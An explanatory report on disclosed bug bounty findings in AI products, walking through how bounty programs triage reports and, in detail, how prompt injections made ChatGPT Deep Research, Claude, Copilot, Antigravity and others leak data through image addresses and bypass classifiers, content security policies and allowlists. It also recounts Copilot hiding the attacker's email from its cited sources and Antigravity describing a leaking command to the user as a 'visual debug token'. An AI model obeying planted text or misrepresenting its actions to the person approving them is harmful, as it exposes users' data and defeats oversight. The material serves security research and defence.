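# What publicly disclosed bug bounty reports on AI products have revealed

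## What is a disclosed AI bounty report?

A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer to pay outside researchers who find security flaws in its products and report them under its rules. Google has run one since 2010, and companies that sell AI products have either started their own or expanded existing ones. A report normally stays between the researcher, the company and the platform that processes it. It becomes a disclosed report when any of them publishes its content, even if no one was paid.

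### The main programs

OpenAI (2023) announced its bug bounty program on April 11, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programs for others, handles submissions and payments. The program excluded model safety issues, such as a chatbot agreeing to write malicious code. Bugcrowd's reason was that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program*, 2023).

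Two larger companies, Microsoft and Google, followed that autumn. Microsoft (2023) announced an AI bounty on October 12, starting with the AI features of its search engine Bing, and Google (2023) added criteria for AI flaws to its existing program on October 26. Google announced a separate AI program on October 6, 2025. Until then, its program for abuse of Google products had covered AI reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. OpenAI (2026) opened a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, on March 25 for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI therefore now accepts some of the reports it turned away in 2023, but still not ordinary jailbreaks (prompts a user writes to get a model to break its own content rules).

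Anthropic's programs are harder to date. The company already had an invite-only bounty on HackerOne, a competitor of Bugcrowd, when it announced an expansion on August 8, 2024. Axios covered the expansion in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic wrote at the time that the older program paid for safety problems in released models. Another invite-only safety program began when Anthropic announced it on May 22, 2025. Anthropic also once ran a private program for security flaws in its code and infrastructure, and it now has a public policy for them on HackerOne. The public program had opened by May 7, 2026, the date of one version of the policy, but may well be older.

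### From submission to publication

One report to OpenAI went through nearly every stage a report can, some of them twice. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes when it produced what looked like a stranger's medical information. In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, Uzonyi (2026) used Bugcrowd's activity log to reconstruct what happened next.

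Uzonyi filed a report, and it went to triage, the first review, which decides whether a report is valid, how severe it is and whether someone else sent it earlier. Fortune (2023) reported that decisions took about two hours on average in the first days of OpenAI's program. The reviewer closed Uzonyi's report as "not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. He filed a related report, which a reviewer marked as a duplicate. After he filed another with "URGENT" in the title, OpenAI reopened the case because a wider internal review had confirmed an underlying fault that "occurred only in narrow conditions." The report received the highest severity rating, a $2,000 reward and the status "resolved," which means that the company accepted the flaw and fixed it.

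Uzonyi attributes the false start to a language model's ability to invent a convincing medical record. A reviewer who sees such a record in a screenshot cannot tell whether it was invented or leaked, and running the same prompt again does not help, since an invented record and a rare leak may both fail to reappear. Only someone with access to the company's own records can check, so he proposes that such a person review these reports before anyone closes them. That seems right for a report with specific and consistent personal details, although a program that receives many invented records would need extra staff time to check them.

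Researchers had to negotiate publication separately. On Bugcrowd, the researcher asks for disclosure and writes a summary. Bugcrowd's *Disclosing Submissions* describes two levels of disclosure. Full visibility publishes the whole report with its attachments, while limited visibility publishes only the summary and the timeline with its comments. The company can ask for changes to the summary, lower the level or refuse. Bugcrowd requires the company's explicit permission to disclose even a report that the company rejected. OpenAI at first let Uzonyi say only that he had submitted a report and received an award.

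The page is now public, and its text contradicts itself. The summary still opens with a notice that OpenAI has not approved disclosure. The abstract states that OpenAI confirmed the data belonged to another user, but a later passage states that OpenAI did not confirm this. Perhaps someone revised only part of a draft, possibly at OpenAI's request. The reward, rating and status are reliable because they come from the platform, but the claim about whose data it was depends on this contradictory text.

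### Severity, duplicates and rejections

Bugcrowd rates severity on five levels. The table paraphrases the definitions in Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Priority*.

| Level | What the flaw does |
|---|---|
| P1, critical | Turns an ordinary user into an administrator, lets an attacker run code from afar, enables theft of money, or does comparable harm |
| P2, high | Affects the security of the software and the processes that depend on it |
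| P3, medium | Affects many users and needs little or no action from them |
| P4, low | Affects single users and needs their action or other substantial preconditions |
| P5, informational | Gives an attacker nothing to exploit, or reflects a design or risk that the company accepts |

These one-line definitions leave room for interpretation. Bugcrowd keeps a longer list of baseline ratings for common flaws, but the company that runs each program sets the final priority, so P1 flaws at two companies may not be equally severe. A leak that appears only in narrow conditions is not obviously as severe as remote code execution, so the P1 in Uzonyi's case presumably reflects a judgment about how much medical data matters.

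Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* defines several outcomes for a report other than "resolved". "Unresolved" means that the company accepts the flaw but still has to fix it. "Out of scope" means that the program's rules exclude the flaw, and "not applicable" means that it does not apply to the product. "Not reproducible" means only that the reviewer could not make the flaw happen at that time.

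A report is marked "informational" when the reviewer can reproduce the behavior but the company will not change it, because the issue is minor or another safeguard already covers it. Bugcrowd used to call this "won't fix," but dropped the phrase because it suggested that the company was knowingly leaving a fault in place, when often there was no fault. Bugcrowd's manual for companies lists informational reports as accepted, while its manual for researchers lists them as rejected, though "valid." This difference can affect comparisons of acceptance rates across programs.

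Google still uses "won't fix" for an issue that its security team decides not to track as a separate security bug. An "accepted" status does not guarantee a payment. It means that an engineer has filed a bug with the product team. A panel then takes two to three weeks to vote and may still find that the product works as intended.

Duplicates are a common disappointment for researchers. Under Anthropic's policy, only the first report of a flaw earns a reward, and only if Anthropic can reproduce the flaw. Several flaws with the same underlying cause earn a single reward. Anthropic also warns that reports of new ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, will probably be marked as duplicates while the company prepares a broader fix. On Bugcrowd, a duplicate takes on the status of the original, which may be an issue the company had logged privately, if the company can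 produce evidence of this. Once a company has marked a flaw as resolved, however, a report that the attack still works counts as new and can earn a reward, because it shows that someone has got past the fix.

### Paid, fixed, refused, or never in the program

Uzonyi was clearly paid for the report, but in many other cases it is unclear whether the company paid. Radware, a security company, reported a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent through Bugcrowd on June 18, 2025. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on September 3. Radware does not mention a payment. Companies do fix flaws without paying for the reports, but a researcher's silence about money is not evidence of that, so this case should be classified as fixed, with payment unknown.

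Refusals are not always final either. On November 17, 2025, the security company PromptArmor reported that a viewer developers use to read their applications' logs could leak data. It supplied reproduction steps three days later and answered questions on three other days, but the report was marked "not applicable" on December 4. PromptArmor then published its findings, and on January 22, 2026, OpenAI reopened the report and said that a fix was underway. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* adds that OpenAI had never seen the original report because Bugcrowd had handled the triage. The refusal is therefore evidence about the first review, but little evidence of what OpenAI's own engineers thought of the flaw.

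Some findings never enter a bounty program. OpenAI has a separate encrypted channel for security incidents and asks reporters to attach no conditions. A researcher writing as requilence reported by encrypted email on May 29, 2025 that ChatGPT could show answers meant for other users, and by July 16 had received only an automated reply. Such a report has no bounty status, so it can be counted as neither a refusal nor an acceptance.

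### What the public record can prove

A platform's disclosure page is the best evidence that a company accepted a report and paid for it, because the platform itself records the status, priority and reward. The page can be poor evidence of how the flaw worked, because the researcher writes the summary, the company may have had it changed, and the technical report stays private if the disclosure has limited visibility.

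Researchers' own articles can explain an attack in detail. Radware's describes each step, including failed attempts, thoroughly enough for another specialist to judge whether the attack makes sense. Most refused reports that become public do so through these articles, because a researcher whose report was refused has a reason to publish. But the author chooses which facts to include, often sells security products, and knows the company's side only from its messages.

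A vendor's advisory, usually with a CVE (an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities), shows that the vendor acknowledges the flaw, and often which update fixes it. OpenAI lists its confirmed CVEs on a dedicated page and credits reporters who ask for it. A CVE does not show that anyone earned a bounty. For example, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's coding agent that let an attacker run code on the machine of anyone who opened a malicious folder. Researchers reported it on June 2, 2026, and the advisory came out on September 10, with a CVE number and a note that OpenAI had issued an update. The finding came from Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, not OpenAI's bounty program.

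Annual statistics are the weakest evidence about any single flaw. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* counts more than 70 reports from an invite-only AI hacking event in Tokyo but describes none of them. The figure covers reports filed, whether or not Google found them valid. Such numbers can show how much activity a program attracts and what it costs.

### Prompt injection and the three kinds of finding

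Many of the flaws in AI products involve prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was only meant to read as data, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize the day's email when one message contains an instruction to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The instruction is in white letters on a white background, so the user doesn't see it. The model still receives it and may follow it, because the user's request and the email arrive as one run of text with no firm boundary between them.

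In a prompt injection, a third party writes the instructions and someone else is the victim, whereas a jailbreak is written by the user, who sees the result in their own session. Bounty programs therefore tend to treat injections as a security matter and jailbreaks as a content matter. OpenAI's safety program accepts an injection that works at least half the time, which is a sensible threshold because the same input can produce different results.

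An AI-specific finding is a flaw that exists only because a model interprets text or produces output that other software trusts. In Radware's report, for example, researchers sent an email that looked like a routine note about a restructuring but contained instructions that its formatting could hide from a human reader. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail, the agent took an employee's name and address from another message, encoded them, and sent them to an attacker-controlled server by opening a web address that contained them. The user did not click on anything. An email program without a model would only have displayed the message.

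A conventional finding is one that would exist in the same form if the product contained no model. SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft* describes one that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found in Codex. Before Codex works on a project, it copies the code from GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and the user picks a branch, which is a named version of the project. Codex passed the branch name to a command line without cleaning it, so an attacker could hide commands in the name that made the machine reveal the access token, the secret string that opens the user's GitHub account. Any automatic build tool could have had the same flaw. OpenAI rated it critical, made its first fixes within a week of the report in December 2025, and finished in January 2026.

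A mixed finding depends on both a conventional security fault and manipulation of the model. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported that the sealed environment in which ChatGPT runs code had an unnoticed path to the internet, and that a malicious prompt could make the model send a conversation's contents through it. The prompt turned a network isolation fault, of a kind any hosting company might have, into a leak of chats.

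Neither the product's name nor the report's title determines which kind a finding is. Uzonyi's last submission has "Prompt Injection" in its title, but he says nobody had injected anything. He suspects a fault in how OpenAI's servers store or retrieve users' data, which would make the finding conventional, but OpenAI has not published the cause.

Flaws in AI products also differ from flaws found with the help of AI, though companies tend to announce the two together. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* introduced both the AI bounty and CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws in code. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in widely used open-source software. Those flaws are in other people's ordinary programs, so they belong more in a history of security research than in a record of how chatbots fail. The two overlap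 when a researcher uses a model to look for flaws in an AI product. Such reports are not always welcome. Anthropic's bounty policy requires a working demonstration with every submission and lets the company close a theoretical report "written by AI" as not applicable.

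## How do chat assistants leak data through images?

Radware's attack on Deep Research worked because the agent could open web addresses. A chat assistant with no tools can leak data in much the same way if its chat window displays images from the internet. This flaw is called markdown image exfiltration, and since 2023 researchers have reported it in dozens of products, including some whose makers had already fixed it elsewhere.

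### From a web page to an attacker's log

Chat assistants usually format their answers in markdown, a notation in which asterisks make text bold. An image in markdown consists of an exclamation mark, a caption in square brackets and a web address in parentheses. When the chat page displays this as an image, the browser immediately requests the picture from that address, as it does on any web page.

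Suppose a user has told an assistant the key-box code for a holiday rental, HERON-42, and later asks it to summarize a page of guest reviews. One review contains a hidden instruction to end the answer with an image from attacker.example and to add any codes from the conversation to the image's address. The model receives the review together with the user's request, and if it follows the instruction, its answer ends with an image whose address is `attacker.example/map.png?note=HERON-42`. When the chat page renders the answer, the browser requests the image from attacker.example, and the server there records the full address, including the code. The user doesn't have to click on anything and may not see the image, because the server can send back a single transparent pixel.

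The attack needs a model that obeys the planted text and a chat page that loads images from anywhere. No vendor can yet guarantee that its model will ignore planted text every time. The programmer Simon Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running collection of such cases, argues that the attacker's way of getting the data out is generally the easiest part of the attack to remove. Most of the fixes below remove it and leave the prompt injection itself unsolved.

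### Rehberger's reports of 2023 and 2024

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the flaw to Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within a year. He demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat with text on a web page, which an attacker could have planted in a reader's comment or an advertisement. The text took over the chat as soon as the user started discussing the page. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, he delayed the image by a couple of turns to show that an attacker could also control the timing. The image's address contained an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, along with any passwords on the page. He reported this on April 8, 2023, and Microsoft told him on June 15 that it had a fix in place.

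OpenAI received the same finding on April 9, two days before it opened its bounty program, and answered "won't fix," as Rehberger recounts in Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps*. He considered it a high-severity flaw and kept demonstrating it publicly. OpenAI added a partial defense that December, about eight months after its first answer.

Anthropic was the quickest to close its report. Rehberger uploaded a short biography of Albert Einstein to Claude with an instruction in the middle of a paragraph, and Claude put a summary of the user's earlier messages into an image address. Anthropic closed the report after two weeks, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*.

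Two of the reports concerned Microsoft's Azure AI Playground and Google's Vertex AI, tools developers use to try out models. Neither could yet fetch outside content, so a victim would have had to paste the malicious text into the chat. Rehberger therefore rated both flaws as medium in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* and *Google Cloud Vertex AI*. Google confirmed the Vertex report in 22 minutes, judged it high in impact but low in likelihood, and paid a reward.

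Three months later, Google paid nothing for a very similar report about the assistant in Colab, its service for writing and running code in shared notebooks. The assistant had the same flaw, and the victim again had to paste the text. Rehberger warned that Google would probably soon feed the notebooks themselves to the model, so an attack could come from a stranger's notebook. Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* reports that Google did later add notebook content, after it had fixed the flaw. A program can reasonably pay only for the risk that exists on the day of the report, but that rule would not explain why Google paid for the Vertex report.

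The last report in this group was about the VS Code version of GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. The instruction was in a comment in a source code file that the user asked Copilot to explain. GitHub replied that the flaw was valid and that it was already tracking it. Rehberger learned that there was a fix only after he asked about progress in June 2024, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*.

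| Product | Reported | Fixed | What the vendor changed | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | April 8, 2023 | June 15, 2023 | Images only from a few Bing domains | Not stated |
| ChatGPT | April 9, 2023 | Partly, December 2023 | Server checks each image address | Not stated |
| Claude | July 12, 2023 | July 26, 2023 | User must click to show an image | Not stated |
| Azure AI Playground | July 24, 2023 | September 13, 2023 | Extra space breaks the image notation | Not stated |
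| Vertex AI | August 30, 2023 | By October 19, 2023 | No images or links | Rewarded, amount not stated |
| Colab | November 29, 2023 | By January 2024 | Image leak closed, links remain | None |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | February 25, 2024 | By June 12, 2024 | No markdown images | Not stated |

The dates come from Rehberger's timelines, and he inferred most of the changes by repeating his attacks. In a 2026 post, he dates the Bing fix to May 2023, a month earlier than he did at the time. In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Willison describes a slightly weaker fix than Rehberger does, one that blocks images only from untrusted domains.

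### Instructing the model, hiding images and asking the user

When Rehberger tested Colab, its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions, which the model receives before the user's message) already told the model not to render images. He got past this defense by asking the model to join fragments of text that together made up an image. A system prompt is only more text to the model, so the developer's instructions have no guaranteed priority over an attacker's.

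*The Framing Gap* (2026) later tested how fragile such instructions are, using agents that held a secret, read untrusted content and could send data out through tools. Under one policy against disclosure, the agents leaked in 31.9 percent of trials. The rate fell to zero when the policy banned revealing the secret "in any form", but rose to 48.8 percent when it named particular behaviors without that general ban. These agents leaked through tools rather than images, but the weakness is the same, because they relied on the wording of a prompt as a security control.

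Not rendering images at all is far more dependable. This matters little in a developer's test page, but it is a bigger drawback in a consumer product, where people expect to see charts and photographs. Attackers can also still use links. They can have the assistant write a link with an inviting label and the secret in its address, which sends the data when the user clicks it. Colab shows users a warning page before they follow an outside link, but Rehberger found that links to Google's own domains skipped the warning. Anyone can run a small program on one of those domains through Google's Apps Script service, and he used one to collect the data.

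Claude's "Show Image" button turned an automatic leak into one that needed a click. Rehberger called that fix imperfect. A user who sees only a button cannot tell that the image's address contains the conversation. PromptArmor recommends a confirmation that displays the full address, which an attentive user could check for leaked data, at least when the attacker has not encoded the data.

### Checking each address

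*OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger's post on Embrace The Red, describes how OpenAI checked images individually. The ChatGPT web page sent each image's address to an OpenAI server and loaded the image only if the server marked it safe. OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Rehberger set up 36 image addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them passed the check. He then leaked the word "hi" by having ChatGPT load the images for "h" and "i."

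This was slow, and it worked only for characters that happened to pass. A larger gap was that the web page itself had to request the check. The iPhone app at the time did not request it, so it still had the original flaw. Claude's iOS app had a similar gap. According to a researcher's announcement on Willison's blog (2024), it leaked data through images until Anthropic fixed it in late 2024, more than a year after fixing the web version.

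The security company Tenable (2025) also found a way past OpenAI's check. It reported the bypass on December 10, 2024, and published it before OpenAI had a solution. OpenAI said on July 11, 2025 that it had improved the check, according to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). Rehberger had shown other bypasses at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2024. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he writes that they stopped working around August 2025, which was 28 months after his first report.

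OpenAI finally explained its method in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). The company decided against a list of trusted websites because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. Instead, OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that collects addresses from the public web and has no access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if the crawler has already seen that exact address. An address that ends in HERON-42 would fail this check because it did not exist until the model wrote it. ChatGPT would then either look for another source or show the user a warning.

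The letter-by-letter trick still works, but it is harder. An attacker can publish one page for each letter and digit, wait for the crawler to record all 36, and then have the model open them in the order that spells the secret. This is slow, but it still matters when the secret is as short as a six-digit login code. Rehberger suggests refusing to load the same address twice in one session, which would make it harder to spell a secret with a repeated character. He had not tested whether OpenAI already does this.

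Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT's defenses now stop many more leaks than the model would alone. In *The Framing Gap*, ChatGPT leaked in none of 48 valid trials, while the model accessed directly through OpenAI's programming interface leaked in up to 100 percent. The experimenters could not see inside ChatGPT, so they do not attribute the difference to the address check or any other single defense. OpenAI also applies the check when its Atlas browser and Deep Research open pages, according to its *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. Rehberger still worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of new products. One OpenAI product, the log viewer that PromptArmor reported in November 2025, rendered such images without protection.

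### Content security policies and the domains they allow

Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat relied on a content security policy, a website's list of the domains from which the browser may load images, scripts and other content. The policy Rehberger saw allowed images from four Bing domains, so if the model wrote an image with an address at attacker.example, the browser would refuse to request it. Outsiders can read such a policy, unlike OpenAI's check. The policy's weakness is that it approves whole domains, and an allowed domain may belong to someone else or host a service that passes data on.

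Willison has collected two simple examples. Salesforce's policy for its Agentforce assistant still allowed a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and received customers' contact details through it, and Salesforce then corrected the policy. Superhuman, an email program, allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A Google Form can store data sent in its URL, so when the browser requested the supposed image, it submitted the contents of the user's emails to the attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

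GitHub was stricter. Its policy blocked outside images, and GitHub fetched any in a user's document through its own relay, called Camo. Every Camo address carries a cryptographic signature that only GitHub can produce, so a model could not write a working address with a fresh secret in it. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher at the company got around this in June 2025. He had GitHub sign one image address for each letter and symbol in advance, then put them all into an invisible comment on a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). When another user asked Copilot Chat about the pull request, it followed instructions in the comment to spell out private text as a row of these images, each a transparent pixel.

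The order of the requests revealed the text. The researcher had Copilot add a random number to each address so that the browser would not reuse a stored copy when a letter came up again. He recovered the description of an unpublished vulnerability from a private project, and in another test he had Copilot search private code for cloud access keys. Legit Security gives the severity as 9.6 out of 10. GitHub had turned off images in Copilot Chat by August 14 to fix the flaw. Rehberger had received confirmation 14 months earlier that the VS Code version was fixed, so Copilot Chat had been protected from this attack in one interface but not in another.

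### EchoLeak

The most elaborate of these attacks in 2025 was on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions by searching an employee's email, files and Teams chats. Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, reported it to Microsoft that January, according to Willison in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. It became public on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711, and Goldman (2025) reported it exclusively in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Aim's head of research, Ravia (2025), gives the technical account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

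The attacker starts by sending the victim an email. Copilot reads only the passages that seem relevant to a question, so the email has to look relevant to many questions. Aim's researchers considered varying the spelling of repeated passages, which can change how retrieval software classifies a text while the model still understands it. But they did not know which retrieval software Copilot used, so they took the cruder approach of writing one long email with sections on subjects such as onboarding, leave of absence and common personnel questions, and put the same instructions in each. Copilot then found the email when the user asked about any of several topics.

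Microsoft had a classifier to block prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim's email got past it because it was worded as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Ordinary office email often contains requests too, so a classifier strict enough to catch Aim's email would probably also block a lot of legitimate mail.

The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information it could access into an image address. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but only when they were written in the usual notation. It did not recognize Markdown's reference style, in which the image has a label and the address follows on a separate line. The image therefore reached the user's browser, where the content security policy blocked it because attacker.example was not on the policy's list of allowed sites.

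The browser could still load images from domains on the list. The researchers first found a service on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing platform, that would fetch an outside address on a visitor's behalf, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found a similar service in Microsoft Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Teams server then contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address. The email also asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources it showed the user.

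Ravia calls this the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, but Rehberger's Bing Chat attack had also leaked data without a click two years earlier. That attack required the user to open the attacker's page, while Copilot fetched the attacker's email by itself. The victim still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Ravia does not give a success rate. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

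EchoLeak relied on both an injected email and a well-known kind of web flaw, a server that would fetch any address a stranger supplied.

### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot again, this time from its enterprise search page. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on June 15, describes three weaknesses, all necessary for the attack.

The search page accepted a query in its web address, so a link could open a search already filled in. Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search text. An attacker could therefore send an employee a link to a real Microsoft domain. One click would start a search of the employee's mailbox and instruct Copilot to put an email's subject line, which could contain a login code, into an image address.

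Microsoft had anticipated dangerous output, so when Copilot finished an answer, the page wrapped any HTML (the code that makes up web pages) in a block that made the browser display it as plain text. But Copilot's answers appear on the screen piece by piece while the model is still writing, so the browser requested the image before the page wrapped the code. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

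The content security policy still blocked images from the attacker's server, but it allowed images from Bing. Bing lets people search with an image by supplying its address, and Bing's servers then fetch the image for analysis. The attacker's link had Copilot write a Bing image address that contained a second address, which pointed to the attacker's server and included the subject line. When the browser requested the image from Bing, Bing's servers requested the second address and so sent the subject line to the attacker. The policy didn't apply to this second request because it came from Bing's servers rather than the browser.

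Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it and listed it as CVE-2026-42824. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* noted no reports of real attacks.

Much of this was foreseeable. The policy that Ravia printed in full in 2025 already listed Bing among the allowed image sources. Tenable's advisory from that July described prompts in links to ChatGPT, and OpenAI had responded by adding protection against links that submit a prompt automatically. Varonis had found the same weakness in the consumer version of Copilot, in an earlier attack called Reprompt, and was surprised that it also worked on the enterprise version. Microsoft closed the Teams route after EchoLeak, but SearchLeak needed only one other service on an allowed domain that would fetch an address supplied by an outsider. Varonis recommends reviewing every allowed domain for such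 services and cleaning the output before the browser renders it.

### Why new products still have the flaw

In February 2024, *Exploiting HuggingFace’s Assistants to Extract Users’ Data* (Dror and Lanyado, 2024) showed that a malicious custom assistant on HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat app, could collect users' email addresses through images. Almost two years later, PromptArmor found that an outside web page could leak data the same way, without a malicious assistant. In its demonstration, a user uploads a confidential file of quarterly figures, adds a page of customer reviews, and asks how to win back an unhappy reviewer. Text hidden in the page prompts the model to include a picture of the figures for the reviewer. The model writes an image address that contains the figures, and the browser sends them out when it tries to load the image.

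PromptArmor reported the HuggingChat flaw on December 1, 2025, got no reply, and published it while it was still unfixed, according to its report *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*. It proposed a content security policy and a warning before outside images load. Other vendors had been using both since 2023, so the fixes were already known. HuggingChat also offers models from many developers, so Hugging Face can hardly rely on every model to resist planted text.

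Google Antigravity, a program for writing software with AI agents, inherited the flaw from Windsurf's code, which Google had licensed for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, and they still worked when he tried them on Antigravity in the week of its release that November, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. He planted instructions in a source code file and asked Antigravity to explain the file. The agent then opened another file, where developers keep passwords and keys, and leaked its contents through an image. He found that Antigravity could also leak data through the tool it uses to read web pages, and PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a third method, which uses its built-in browser.

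Images can also leak data outside the chat window. In May 2026 Willison described a case in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. A planted instruction could make it send a message containing an image hosted elsewhere, and the data leaked when the user opened the message. Blocking images in the chat window would not have helped, because the mail program loaded the image.

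These cases suggest that the flaw returns because each product needs its own fix. Images can appear in websites, phone apps, code editors, log viewers and emails, which different teams often build. A team that buys code, or adds an assistant to an older product, has to learn about the problem and repeat the fix. The first versions may also seem safe in ordinary testing, since many models refuse obvious requests to steal passwords. Rehberger does not treat these refusals as final, because he has usually found another wording that works.

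### Known, intended or not severe enough

Vendors have declined reports of this kind for several reasons, some stronger than others. *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, by the security company Checkmarx, reproduces two refusals in full. Checkmarx sent Google a report about links in the Gemini assistant on October 5, 2025. Gemini does not render outside images, so the user had to click a link for anything to leak. Google closed the report after four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and wrote that the risk was below its threshold for a security bug. Google removes links it knows to be malicious, but a newly registered domain will not be on its list. Checkmarx accepted the answer but wanted Google to warn users. Google's position is reasonable for links, since an assistant that could not link to unfamiliar websites would be much less useful.

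Checkmarx reported to Microsoft that Copilot Chat, after consulting a malicious article, leaked a secret key from the developer's computer through an image that loaded without a click. Microsoft closed the report on November 4, 2025 without a fix. It wrote that the attack needed several actions outside the default settings, did not work reliably and came with warnings. It also wrote that users are expected to review and trust the code they run. The point about reliability could be right, as Checkmarx does not give a success rate. The point about trusted code is weaker, because the instructions came from a web article, not from code the developer had chosen to run.

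Google's answers about Antigravity varied. When a researcher known as P1njc70r reported the image leak, Google said it was intended behavior. According to Deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), Google called a related flaw expected behavior, a known issue and out of scope. Google then publicly listed data leaks through prompt injection as known issues it was working to fix, which made new reports of them ineligible for rewards. Rehberger guesses that Antigravity's launch caught Google's security team off guard.

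Researchers go unpaid whether a flaw is labeled "known" or "intended", but the difference matters to users because a known issue should eventually be fixed, while intended behavior will stay. Google can hardly have considered the image leak unavoidable, since it had already blocked outside images in Gemini. Excluding known issues from payment is defensible as long as a team is actually repairing them, because paying for the same flaw many times in the meantime would serve little purpose.

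Seven months after the launch, the leak still worked. Odson and Morris (2026), in *Faking the Pipeline*, hid instructions in the title of a web page and told Antigravity to do what the page said. The agent read the computer's stored settings, found a key the researchers had planted, and sent it out in an image address. The test favored the attacker, since few people tell an agent to obey a page they have not read. But it also tested the argument that a person will notice and stop an attack. Antigravity asked the user for approval before it acted, and the user gave it. But Antigravity had described the action as generating a "visual debug token," without mentioning the command it would run or the server it would contact.

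## How could ChatGPT accounts be taken over through ordinary web flaws?

ChatGPT is a website with logins, links and stored files, so it can have the same flaws as other websites. In 2023 and 2024, four researchers found ways into other people's ChatGPT accounts or conversations without manipulating the model. Three used web cache deception, in which an attacker gets a shared cache to store a victim's private page and then fetches the copy. The fourth got his own code to run on ChatGPT's pages.

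### What a shared cache does

Busy websites usually put a cache between their server and their visitors. ChatGPT used one run by the company Cloudflare. The first time someone requests a file, the cache gets it from the server and keeps a copy. Anyone who then requests the same address receives the copy, which is faster and saves the server work.

Caching suits files that are the same for everyone, such as logos and the style sheets that set a site's fonts and colors. It doesn't suit pages that show users their own data. Cloudflare's *Understanding Our Cache and the Web Cache Deception Attack* (2017) describes two steps for deciding what to store. The cache first looks at the end of the address. By default, 37 file endings always make a request eligible for storage, including .css for style sheets and .jpg for photographs. The cache then checks the server's response for an instruction not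 to store it, such as "private" or "no-store." Neither step checks whether a file whose address ends in .css is actually a style sheet.

Suppose a library shows its readers their loans at `library.example/loans`. Some servers ignore extra text at the end of an address, so `library.example/loans/cover.css` also returns the loans page, even though no file called cover.css exists. An attacker sends this link to a logged-in reader. When the reader opens it, the server returns that reader's loans, and a cache stores the page because the address ends in .css. The attacker then requests the same address without logging in and receives the reader's page.

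The flaw arises because the cache and the server follow different rules, though each rule is reasonable by itself. *Web cache deception*, a training guide from the security testing software company PortSwigger, lists other such differences. For example, some servers treat a semicolon as the end of the page's name, while most caches treat it as an ordinary character.

The security researcher Omer Gil published the attack in early 2017, six years before anyone reported it in ChatGPT. It was still fairly common in 2020, when researchers tested 340 websites and found 37 vulnerable, according to APNIC's *Web cache deception escalates* (2022). They entered marked text into private fields of their own accounts and checked whether they could retrieve it without logging in, so they could not test sites that had nowhere to enter or display such text.

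### Nagli's report and the session address

Gal Nagli, founder of the security company Shockwave, examined the requests that ChatGPT's website made when a user logged in. One went to `chat.openai.com/api/auth/session`, and the server returned the user's name, email address, picture and access token. Anyone who held the token could act as that user without a password.

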